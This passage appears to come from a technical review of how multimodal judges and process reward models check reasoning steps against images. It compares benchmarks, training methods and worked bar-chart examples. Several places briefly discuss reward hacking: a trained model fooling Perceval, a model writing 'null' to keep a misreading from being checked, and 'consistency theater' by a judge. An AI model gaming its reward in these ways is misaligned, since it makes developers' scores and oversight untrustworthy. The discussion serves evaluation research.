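The judge that accepted every description still produced about 95% of the improvement for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, but less than 40% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Ong and colleagues suggest that the larger models perceive images better, which would leave fewer misreadings for a judge to catch. A step judge can therefore be very useful for picking answers even if it cannot detect a false statement about the image.

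### Step labels from people

VisualProcessBench, which Wang and colleagues published with their judge, is the usual test of step judges. It has 2,866 solutions that models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for questions from five benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. Thirteen people, who could see the image, the question and the correct answer, labelled the 26,950 steps in these solutions. They marked 16,585 steps correct, 7,691 incorrect and 2,674 neutral, meaning they added no reasoning or information.

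The labelling took three days. If those were eight-hour days, each step got about 42 seconds, which is little time to check a claim about a geometry diagram. The researchers reviewed about 10% of the samples in each batch and sent batches with mistakes back for relabelling.

A judge has to find every incorrect step, including those after the first error, and is scored by macro-F1, excluding neutral steps. A judge that called every step correct would be right on about 68% of them, but its F1 would be 81.2 for correct steps and 0 for incorrect ones, which average to 40.6. Guessing by coin toss would score about 48.

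Several early judges did no better than that. InternVL2.5-8B scored 48.0, with an F1 of 76.8 for correct steps and 19.2 for incorrect ones. Wang and colleagues found that such models labeled most steps correct.

Later tests include stronger judges. In *Grounding the Score*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested several general-purpose models and trained their own step judge, EVPV-PRM. In *VRPRM*, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to reason before it scores.

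| Judge | Kind | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General model | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | General model | 58.5 |
| GPT-4o | General model | 60.3 |
| Ong and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter judge | Trained step judge | 61.9 |
| VisualPRM, 8 billion parameters | Trained step judge | 62.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General model | 67.1 |
| EVPV-PRM, 7 billion parameters | Trained step judge | 67.5 |
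| VRPRM | Trained step judge | 69.2 |

Small differences in the table mean little, because the figures come from four papers with different procedures. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 60.5 in one paper and 57.2 in another. The general models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the table doesn't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

The labels also don't separate misreadings of the image from bad inferences. *Grounding the Score* used Gemini 2.5 Pro to assign a cause to each incorrect step, with people correcting a subset, and reports that misreadings were the dominant cause. A high score on this benchmark therefore probably requires some ability to check perception steps. But a higher score doesn't always come with a better ability to catch false descriptions. Of Ong and colleagues' two judges, the smaller scored higher on VisualProcessBench, 61.9 to 58.6, but the larger was better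 at spotting altered descriptions.

### Taking the image away from a step judge

Wang, Guan and colleagues also removed the image from their step judge. In its full form, the judge receives both the image and a list of facts extracted from it, which belongs to a method for verifying visual premises. These are its scores on VisualProcessBench with different inputs:

| What the judge receives | Macro-F1 |
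|---|---|
| Image and extracted facts | 67.5 |
| Image without the facts | 64.1 |
| Extracted facts without the image | 54.9 |
| Caption without the image | 52.5 |
| Neither image nor visual description | 48.2 |

When this judge had no extracted facts, removing the image lowered its score by about 16 points. A caption recovered only about a quarter of that loss. The whole-answer judges that Zou and colleagues tested lost at most about 4 points of accuracy without the image. The scales are different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that step verdicts depend more on the image than whole-answer verdicts do.

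The score of 48.2 is about chance, which is surprisingly low because a text-only judge should at least be able to catch false arithmetic. The judge was trained with images, so if the researchers removed them only for the test, some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input. A judge trained on text alone might do better. Another result from the same experiments also suggests that unusual input can lower this judge's score. When the researchers deleted much of the list of facts, the score fell to 35.8, far below its score with no list at all.

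The comparison also combines perception and inference steps, so it doesn't show whether the losses fell mainly on the perception steps, as they should if the judge had been checking those steps against the image.

Images can make a judge less accurate when the text is sufficient. The judge in *Fine-MFA* (2026) does a related job, reading the record of a task that an AI agent failed and identifying the stage and cause of the failure. On 125 records where the text was sufficient, removing all images raised the judge's accuracy in naming the stage from 52.8% to 63.2%, but lowered its accuracy in naming the cause from 29.6% to 24.8%.

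### Counting the false descriptions

A judge can also measure how often a model misdescribes images. Uppaal and colleagues, whose judge checks only the perception steps, use its verdicts to calculate the unfaithful perception rate over a whole dataset:

unfaithful perception rate = (perception steps that misdescribe the image) / (all perception steps)

For the bar chart, B has a rate of 100% because both of its readings are false. A and C have a rate of 0%, and so does D if the judge treats "the chart clearly shows a rise of 15" as a perception step, because the statement is true. The rate also depends on how much a model describes. If B also mentioned that the chart has two bars and shows annual sales, its rate would drop to 50% with the same two errors.

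ThinkLite-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, had a rate of 8.4% on MMVP, 13.4% on MMEvalPro and 22.0% on HallusionBench, three sets of questions that test perception. It answered only 35.0% of the MMVP questions correctly, so the judge accepted the descriptions that came with most of its wrong answers.

The rates depend on the judge, Claude Sonnet 4. To check it, two people labelled the steps of 300 rationales, which averaged 5.7 steps and 0.6 false descriptions each. Uppaal and colleagues compared the results using the intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement.

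| Judge | Number of perception steps | Number of false descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.93 | 0.69 |

The best judges closely matched people in deciding which steps were about the image, but agreed with them less about which of those steps were false. On the science questions, Claude Sonnet 4's correlation with people on false descriptions was 0.56, below the 0.6 that Uppaal and colleagues consider acceptable.

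These correlations compare how many steps in each rationale received a given label, not which steps received it. If a person rejected the first reading in a rationale and the judge rejected the second, they would count as agreeing perfectly. The human labellers were the paper's own authors. The check is better evidence for using the judge to compare rates across datasets than for trusting its verdict on a particular step.

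### Rewriting the steps that a judge rejects

Uppaal and colleagues use step verdicts to repair rationales as well. The procedure needs no training:

1. The model writes its rationale, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks for the first perception step that misdescribes the image.
2. The model rewrites that step, with an instruction to base it on the image. It gets up to three attempts.
3. The model continues from the rewritten step, and the check starts again.

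This is how ThinkLite-VL's results changed:

| Dataset | Unfaithful perception rate, before | After | Answer accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMEvalPro | 13.4% | 4.8% | 78.7% | 82.8% |
| HallusionBench | 22.0% | 7.9% | 55.3% | 64.3% |
| MMVP | 8.4% | 1.7% | 35.0% | 39.7% |

The evidence for the drop in the rate is partly circular, because the model rewrites a step until one Claude model accepts it, and another Claude model then measures the result. A misreading that both Claude models missed would go uncorrected and count as faithful, and the two agreed almost perfectly on which steps were false, with an F1 of 97.8.

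The gain in accuracy is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on either judge's opinion. But these are multiple-choice questions, and telling a model that its reading of the image is wrong can rule out an answer, so some of the improvement may come from Claude's stronger perception. When ThinkLite-VL checked its own steps on MMVP, the rate fell only from 8.4% to 6.5%, and accuracy fell from 35.0% to 33.3%.

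The model also failed to fix 40% of the steps that Claude rejected. Of 5,532 rejected steps, it fixed 2,096 on the first attempt and 1,219 on the next two, leaving 2,217 unfixed. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that the model lacked the visual knowledge to describe the details in those steps correctly. For example, if a model can't read the 2022 bar in a chart, telling it that "the 2022 bar stands at 60" is false won't help it find the right value.

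### A judge trained only to find misreadings

Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, built Perceval, a judge that checks a response's claims about the image and quotes the false ones. It does not check inferences. For B, it should return both readings but not the subtraction. For C, it should return nothing. Min and colleagues trained it on responses from Qwen2.5-VL, mostly to questions about finding small objects in large pictures, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had marked the false claims.

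They used Perceval to adjust group relative policy optimization, the method that Park and colleagues used to train their judge. Normally, every token (a word or part of a word) in a response gets the same training signal, called the advantage:

*Â* = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage makes the tokens more likely in future and a negative one makes them less likely. Perceval lowers it for the tokens in false claims:

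*Â*′ = *Â* − *α* × |*Â*|

Here *α* sets the strength of the penalty, and Min and colleagues settled on 0.1.

Suppose the group consists of rationales A to D, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so A, B and D get an advantage of about 0.58 and C gets −1.73. If Perceval catches both misreadings in B, the penalty lowers the advantage of those misreadings to 0.52. Training still makes them more likely, though slightly less than it does A's correct readings. C's readings are also correct, but training makes them less likely because C's final answer is wrong and they keep the advantage of −1.73.

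Even so, the penalty improved results in 14 of 16 comparisons. Min and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, with and without the penalty, and tested them on eight benchmarks. On V*, a test of finding small details in large pictures, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 80.1% to 83.3% and the larger one's from 84.3% to 86.4%. V* has only 191 questions, so the gains amount to six and four questions. Scores on the MATH-Vision benchmark rose by about 3 points for both models, although Min and colleagues applied the penalty only to perception questions.

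With a stronger penalty (*α* = 0.3), the smaller model's accuracy on V* fell to 78.5%, below its score with no penalty. Min and colleagues think this happened because Perceval flags whole phrases, so a large penalty also punishes the harmless words in them. They compared values of *α* on some of the benchmarks they report, so the gains at 0.1 may look slightly better than they are.

The share of responses that Perceval flagged fell early in training and then levelled off. Min and colleagues take this as a sign that the model wasn't learning to fool the judge, because otherwise the share would have kept falling. This is weak evidence, since a model could also settle into misreadings that Perceval misses, which wouldn't show up in its flags.

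Perceval can also correct a response after training. The model's text is cut off just before the first false claim, and the model writes the rest again, for up to a set number of rounds. Min and colleagues compared this with majority voting over the same number of samples, using the 3-billion-parameter model:

| Rounds or samples | V*, majority vote | V*, cutting and rewriting | BLINK, majority vote | BLINK, cutting and rewriting |
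|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 85.3% | 88.0% | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| 8 | 85.9% | 88.0% | 48.4% | 49.3% |
| 16 | 85.9% | 89.5% | 48.4% | 49.5% |

Voting stopped improving at eight samples, as happens when a model keeps misreading the image the same way. Rewriting continued to help, but it gained only about one point on BLINK, a broader test of visual perception. Each round also requires Perceval to check the response again, so equal numbers of rounds and samples don't use equal compute. Adding a note about the error before the model continued gave no further improvement overall. At 16 rounds, the model scored 88.5% on V* with the note and 89.5% without it.

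## Which methods make a judge check claims against the image?

Perceval learned from responses in which another model had marked the false claims about the image. Most judges instead learn from pairs of responses with a label for the better one, and the label doesn't show whether the image affected the choice. If the wording alone predicts the labels, a judge can do well in training without using the image.

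### Shortcuts in the training data

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, looked for such shortcuts in reward models, which are judges that give each response a single score *r*. Training pushes the better response's score above the worse one's by reducing this loss for each pair:

*L* = −log σ(*r* of the better response − *r* of the worse response)

Here σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ). The loss is about 0.69 when the scores are equal and approaches zero as the better response's score rises further above the other's.

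The preference pairs came from three sets. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V chose the better responses. In POVID, the worse response is a standard answer with hallucinations inserted. In RLHF-V, people corrected the errors in models' responses. The table shows each judge's accuracy on new pairs from the set it was trained on.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
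| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

Removing the images from both training and testing lowered scores by only 1.2 points on average. On POVID, a judge trained and tested without images almost always identified the response with inserted hallucinations. Inserted text often describes things unrelated to the question, so a judge can learn to mark down irrelevant description. This makes it more plausible that Perception-Judge, which was also trained on altered responses, learned partly from their wording.

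The shortcuts didn't carry over to other data. When Li and colleagues tested each image-trained judge on the two sets it hadn't trained on, average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 68.1%. The judge with a perfect score on POVID got 47.8% on RLHF-V, slightly below chance. The amount of training data made little difference. A judge trained on 3,000 VLFeedback instructions scored 78.8% on the other two sets, compared with 79.3% for one trained on 79,000.

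To connect these failures to the text, they split the unfamiliar pairs by whether the text-only judge got them right. The judge trained with images was, on average, 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only judge got wrong. Some of those pairs may have been harder, but a gap this large suggests that both judges had learned similar cues from the wording.

### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

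Their remedy is to train a text-only judge alongside the main one and use its failures to set the weight of each pair:

weight = *L*ₜₑₓₜ / (*L*ₜₑₓₜ + *L*)

*L*ₜₑₓₜ is the text-only judge's loss and *L* is the main judge's. Suppose the training data includes two pairs of rationales, A with B and A with C, and A is labelled better in both. The main judge scores A 1 point higher in each pair, so its loss on each is 0.313. The text-only judge scores A 3 points higher than C because C contains a false subtraction, but it gives A and B equal scores.

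| Pair | Text-only loss | Main loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.049 | 0.313 | 0.13 |
| A and B | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.69 |

The pair that requires reading the bars counts about five times as much as the one that requires only arithmetic. The text-only judge is needed only during training, so the main judge takes no extra compute to run afterward.

Reweighting raised average accuracy on unfamiliar data from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. The gains on unfamiliar data were smaller for models with 2 and 4 billion parameters, at 6.4 and 6.8 points.

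Li and colleagues also had the judges pick the best of 64 answers. Without a judge, the answering model scored 43.4 on MMVet. A judge trained in the usual way on RLHF-V lowered the score to 39.9, while the reweighted version raised it to 44.5. Reweighting helped in all nine combinations of training set and benchmark. However, GPT-4o graded the answers, so its weaknesses as a judge could affect these scores.

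The method depends on having enough pairs that need the image. A set like POVID, where a text-only judge gets nearly everything right, has few such pairs to emphasise. The method also doesn't constrain how the judge reaches its verdict, so a user still can't see which claims the judge checked.

### Describe, list the claims, verify, then score

Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, make the judge write out its checks. Their judge compares two responses in five stages:

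1. It describes what the images show.
2. It lists the claims that each response makes.
3. It checks each claim against its own description.
4. It compares the responses on a set of criteria, such as accuracy and clarity.
5. It gives each response a score from 1 to 10, with no ties.

The judge describes the image first because vision-language models tend to attend less to the image as they write more text. Given rationales A and B, the judge might write that the bars are at 40 and 55, list the values in each rationale, and find that only A's match.

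The judge sees both responses before it writes its description, so unlike the captioning judge that Zou and colleagues tested, it can look for the details that the responses mention. But it could also copy a false detail from a response into its description, as a judge did earlier when it listed a value for Russia that wasn't in the chart.

Kumar and colleagues first tried the procedure as a prompt, without training the model. They used Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and ran each test on 500 pairs from Multimodal RewardBench 2, a benchmark of human preferences.

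| Instructions | Image editing | Multimodal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended reasoning | 62.4% | 53.4% |
| Five stages | 66.2% | 55.1% |

The gains are 3.8 and 1.7 points, or about 19 and 8 pairs. The reasoning test is the relevant one for rationales, since the judge in the image-editing test picks the better of two edited pictures. A gain of 8 pairs in 500 could easily be chance, and 55.1% is still close to guessing.

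### Training with a consistency reward

The larger gain came from training. The model first imitated written examples of the five stages, then went through reinforcement learning with a reward made up of three parts:

- up to 0.2 points for using the required format
- 1 point for preferring the right response
- 1 point for consistency

To test consistency, Kumar and colleagues swap the two responses in the input, along with every reference to them in the judge's description, claims and checks. They then delete the comparison and scores and have the judge write them again. The judge earns the point if it still prefers the same response in its new position. Before they added this reward, the judge picked the first response about twice as often as the second. Afterwards, it picked each about equally often.

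These are the results on the full benchmark, which has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks:

| Judge | Multimodal reasoning | All four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, untrained | 57.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| MJ1 | 76.4% | 77.0% |

Training and the five stages together added 19.1 points on reasoning. No experiment separates the effects of the imitation stage, the reward for correct choices and the reward for consistency, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from rewarding consistency. MJ1 has the highest overall score, but Gemini 3 Pro did better on reasoning, and Khanbayov and Kurban put human accuracy on the benchmark at over 90%.

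A judge can also be consistent without looking at the image. If it always prefers the longer response, it will pick the same response when the order is swapped and earn the consistency reward every time. Only the reward for correct choices would discourage this preference, and only on pairs where the longer response is worse. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the consistency reward doesn't improve grounding on pairs that can be decided from the text alone. Li and colleagues' results suggest that such pairs may be common.

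Some evidence suggests that consistency depends on the image. The untrained model was most consistent when given the right image, less consistent with a blank one, and least consistent with an image from another question. An accurate description of the wrong image contradicts both responses, which may leave the judge with little basis for choosing between them except their order.

This test came before training, though, so it doesn't show whether rewarding consistency made the model use the image more. The researchers concede that a judge could learn to write coherent checks that don't depend on the image and still pass the swap. They think this "consistency theater" would be hard to learn, but they don't rule it out. Giving the trained judge blank or edited images would be a more direct test.

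### Comparing claims with separately extracted facts

In MJ1, one model reads the image, checks the claims and gives the verdict. In *Grounding the Score*, Wang and colleagues assign the reading to a separate model. Their method, explicit visual premise verification, works on step scores between −1 (wrong) and 1 (correct):

1. The model that writes the rationale attaches to each step the visual fact it relies on, or "null" if the step doesn't rely on one. These facts form a checklist.
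2. An extractor reads the image and the question once and lists what it finds, such as "2021 bar, value 40, confidence 0.95". It can also list relations, such as two lines being parallel, and how the parts of a figure fit together.
3. A program compares each item on the checklist with the extracted facts and gives it a support score *p* between 0 and 1.
4. The support scores for all *M* items produce a single reliability score *r* for the rationale.
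5. The method shrinks the scores of visual steps towards 0 when *r* is low.

For a number, the support score is the extractor's confidence if the extracted value differs from the claimed value by less than 15% of the claimed value. The score is 0 if the difference is larger or the extractor listed no such fact. A claim that the program can't classify gets 0.5.

The reliability score is a geometric mean, with a tiny constant ε = 0.000001 to avoid taking the logarithm of zero:

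*r* = exp( (1/*M*) × Σ log(ε + *p*ⱼ) )

This determines a multiplier *α*, called the gate:

*α* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(*r* − 0.5)))

A visual step's new score is *α* times its old one, and the other steps keep their scores. The gate is close to 0 when *r* is low, 0.5 when *r* is 0.5, and close to 1 when *r* is high. Because of the geometric mean, a single unsupported claim brings *r* close to zero.

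### The four rationales under this method

Suppose the extractor correctly reads the bars as 40 and 55, with a confidence of 0.95 for each, and the step judge never detects a misreading. The judge gives every step 0.9 except C's false subtraction, which gets −0.9. To rank whole solutions, Wang and colleagues convert each step score *R* to (*R* + 1)/2 and take the geometric mean. The last row is a version of B that reads each bar as 10 too high instead of 5 too high.

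| Rationale | Claims supported | *r* | Gate *α* | Score of visual steps | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (40 and 55) | Both | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| B (45 and 60) | Both | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| C (false subtraction) | Both | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| D ("a rise of 15") | None | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| B, misread by 10 (50 and 65) | None | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.62 |

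B gets the same score as A, even though the extractor read both bars correctly. Its readings differ from B's claimed values by 11% and 8%, within the 15% tolerance. The larger misreadings fall outside the tolerance and lower the score. A 5% tolerance would catch B's errors but also penalise correct rationales whenever the extractor was slightly off.

The method doesn't help with C, because the false subtraction isn't a visual step. The step judge has to catch that error itself.

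D gets a neutral score because the extractor lists the two bars but not the difference between them. That is reasonable for a true statement with no support. But the score would rise to about 0.73 if the program couldn't classify D's claim, and to 0.95 if the model had written "null" for the step.

Relying on the model's own labels could become a problem in training, because a model rewarded by this judge could keep a misreading from being checked by writing "null" beside it. In an audit of 1,780 steps, Wang and colleagues found that models failed to declare a visual fact for 5.9% of the steps that needed one. The rate was 10.6% for the smallest model and 1.2% for the largest. Those models weren't rewarded for leaving the label out, so the audit doesn't show what a model would do if the judge's scores were its reward.

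### What the method added to existing judges

The researchers' own step judge, which uses this method, beat VisualPRM by about 5.5 points on VisualProcessBench. They also added the method to six general-purpose judges. The scores are macro-F1:

| Judge | Alone | With the method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 53.6 | 54.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 58.2 | 59.3 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.1 | 68.6 | 1.5 |
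| Doubao Seed 1.6 Vision | 62.8 | 64.9 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.2 | 60.0 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.5 | 65.5 | 6.9 |

Every judge improved overall, and 26 of the 30 results on individual parts of the benchmark went up. The other four fell by 0.9 to 2.3 points.

The gate probably didn't produce these gains. This benchmark counts a step as correct if its score is above zero. In the published formula, the gate multiplies the score by a number between 0 and 1, which can't change its sign and so can't change the verdict. The paper reports small changes in macro-F1 when the gate's threshold moves, which this formula doesn't explain. Unlike the gate, the extracted facts could change the verdicts, because the judges received them as evidence.

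Qwen3-VL-235B, the model that wrote the lists of facts used to train the extractor, improved the most. It could evidently produce such facts when asked, at least when given the correct solution. Its improvement as a judge suggests that it hadn't been making full use of the image when it marked steps.

The gate can matter when a judge ranks whole solutions, because the size of each score counts. These are average accuracies on six benchmarks when a judge picks the best of eight solutions:

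| Model writing the solutions | No judge | VisualPRM | Judge with premise verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 32.8% | 41.4% | 41.7% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 37.2% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 45.4% | 50.7% | 55.2% |

Even here, the gate seems to contribute little. Wang and colleagues also ranked solutions by the share of steps with a positive score, which the gate can't affect. Accuracy was only 0.7 to 1.0 points lower than with the full scores.

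With solutions from the 8-billion-parameter model, premise verification did better than VisualPRM on MathVista (76.3% vs. 68.5%) but worse on MathVerse-VO (29.5% vs. 35.8%), where the whole question appears inside the image.

### A judge trained only on text

*FLEX-Judge* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained a multimodal judge without any images, using written evaluations of text responses. The judge is still image-conditioned because it receives the image when it judges.

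A language model trained to judge text wrote the evaluations. The researchers discarded those whose scores disagreed with GPT-4o's and kept about 1,000 of the longer ones. Half of these score one response and half compare two. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on them took about 90 minutes on two GPUs. LLaVA-Critic, an earlier judge of similar size, was trained on 113,000 examples with images.

The idea is that the model can already read images and only has to learn how to judge. The results on VL-RewardBench support this for some kinds of pairs:

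| Type of pair | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | Flex-Judge, 7 billion parameters | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 37.7% | 46.1% | 49.1% |
| Reasoning | 48.2% | 62.9% | 70.5% |
| Hallucination | 33.1% | 43.4% | 67.6% |

Flex-Judge gained almost 15 points on reasoning and came close to GPT-4o on general questions. On another benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench, it scored 68.6% overall, compared with 71.5% for GPT-4o. A judge can therefore learn a good deal about comparing arguments from text-only examples.

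Flex-Judge chose the wrong response in more than half of the hallucination pairs, so it seems biased toward some feature of the hallucinated responses. A larger, 32-billion-parameter version did slightly better on reasoning, at 64.5%, but slightly worse on hallucination, at 41.9%. By contrast, the 7-billion-parameter MR. Judge, which was trained with images and inserted errors, got more than 82% of the hallucination pairs right.

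As Ko and colleagues added more text examples to the training data, their judge became better at judging text but worse at judging responses about images. They attribute the decline to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on one task erodes abilities that a model learned earlier. *MSRL* (2026) also scales up the text stage, but follows it with a smaller stage of reinforcement learning on multimodal data.

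### What each method costs

| Method | Training | Extra work when judging |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Ordinary preference pairs, plus a second, text-only judge | None |
| MJ1 | 70,000 pairs, with 64 outputs per pair in reinforcement learning | A description, a list of claims and written checks for each pair |
| Premise verification | About 32,000 examples for the extractor and 19,000 solutions for the step judge | One extraction per question and a checklist for each rationale |
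| Flex-Judge | About 1,000 text examples | Written reasoning before each verdict |

Premise verification needs fewer calls per solution when a judge compares many solutions, because they share one extraction. For eight solutions of ten steps each, it needs one extraction and 80 step judgments. TIM-PRM, a step judge that calls a tool for about 21% of steps, would make the same 80 judgments and about 17 tool calls. These are counts of calls, not measured times. BIRCH needs no training but roughly doubles the time per pair.

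### When the check itself is wrong

All these methods depend on a model reading the image correctly. If the extractor reads the bars as 50 and 65 when they are actually 40 and 55, A's correct readings differ from the extracted facts by 25% and 18% of the claimed values, so the method treats them as unsupported. B's false readings differ by only 11% and 8%, so they pass. The step judge in the example would have scored A and B equally without the check, but with it, the judge prefers B.

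People checked the extractor's output for 534 questions and found that 82% of the facts it listed were true. The figure was 83% for numbers and 74% for relations, such as which lines are parallel. If errors in numbers were independent, at least one of any two extracted numbers would be wrong about 31% of the time, although some of those errors would fall within the tolerance.

False facts can also mislead the step judge directly. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the extracted facts so that they no longer matched the right objects, macro-F1 fell to 59.8, compared with 62.1 when they removed the facts.

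As with captions, using a separate model to read the image helps only if it makes different mistakes from the judge. But the extractor and the step judge in this method both started as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and in MJ1 the same model does both jobs.

Khanbayov and Kurban test how well a judge reads the details it has to check. The judge scores a correct rationale and a copy with one false visual claim, both alongside the original image. Averaged over four sets of questions, Gemini-3.5-Flash scored the correct rationale higher 87% of the time, VisualPRM 85%, GPT-4o 65% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 50%.

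These rates may understate how well some judges read, because a tie counts as a failure. VisualPRM may have an advantage if its scores are finer and produce fewer ties. Two of the four sets have only 16 and 22 questions. Still, a developer could run this test before adding a verification procedure. If a judge often misreads the relevant details even when asked about them directly, a judge that reads images more accurately would help more than another round of checking.
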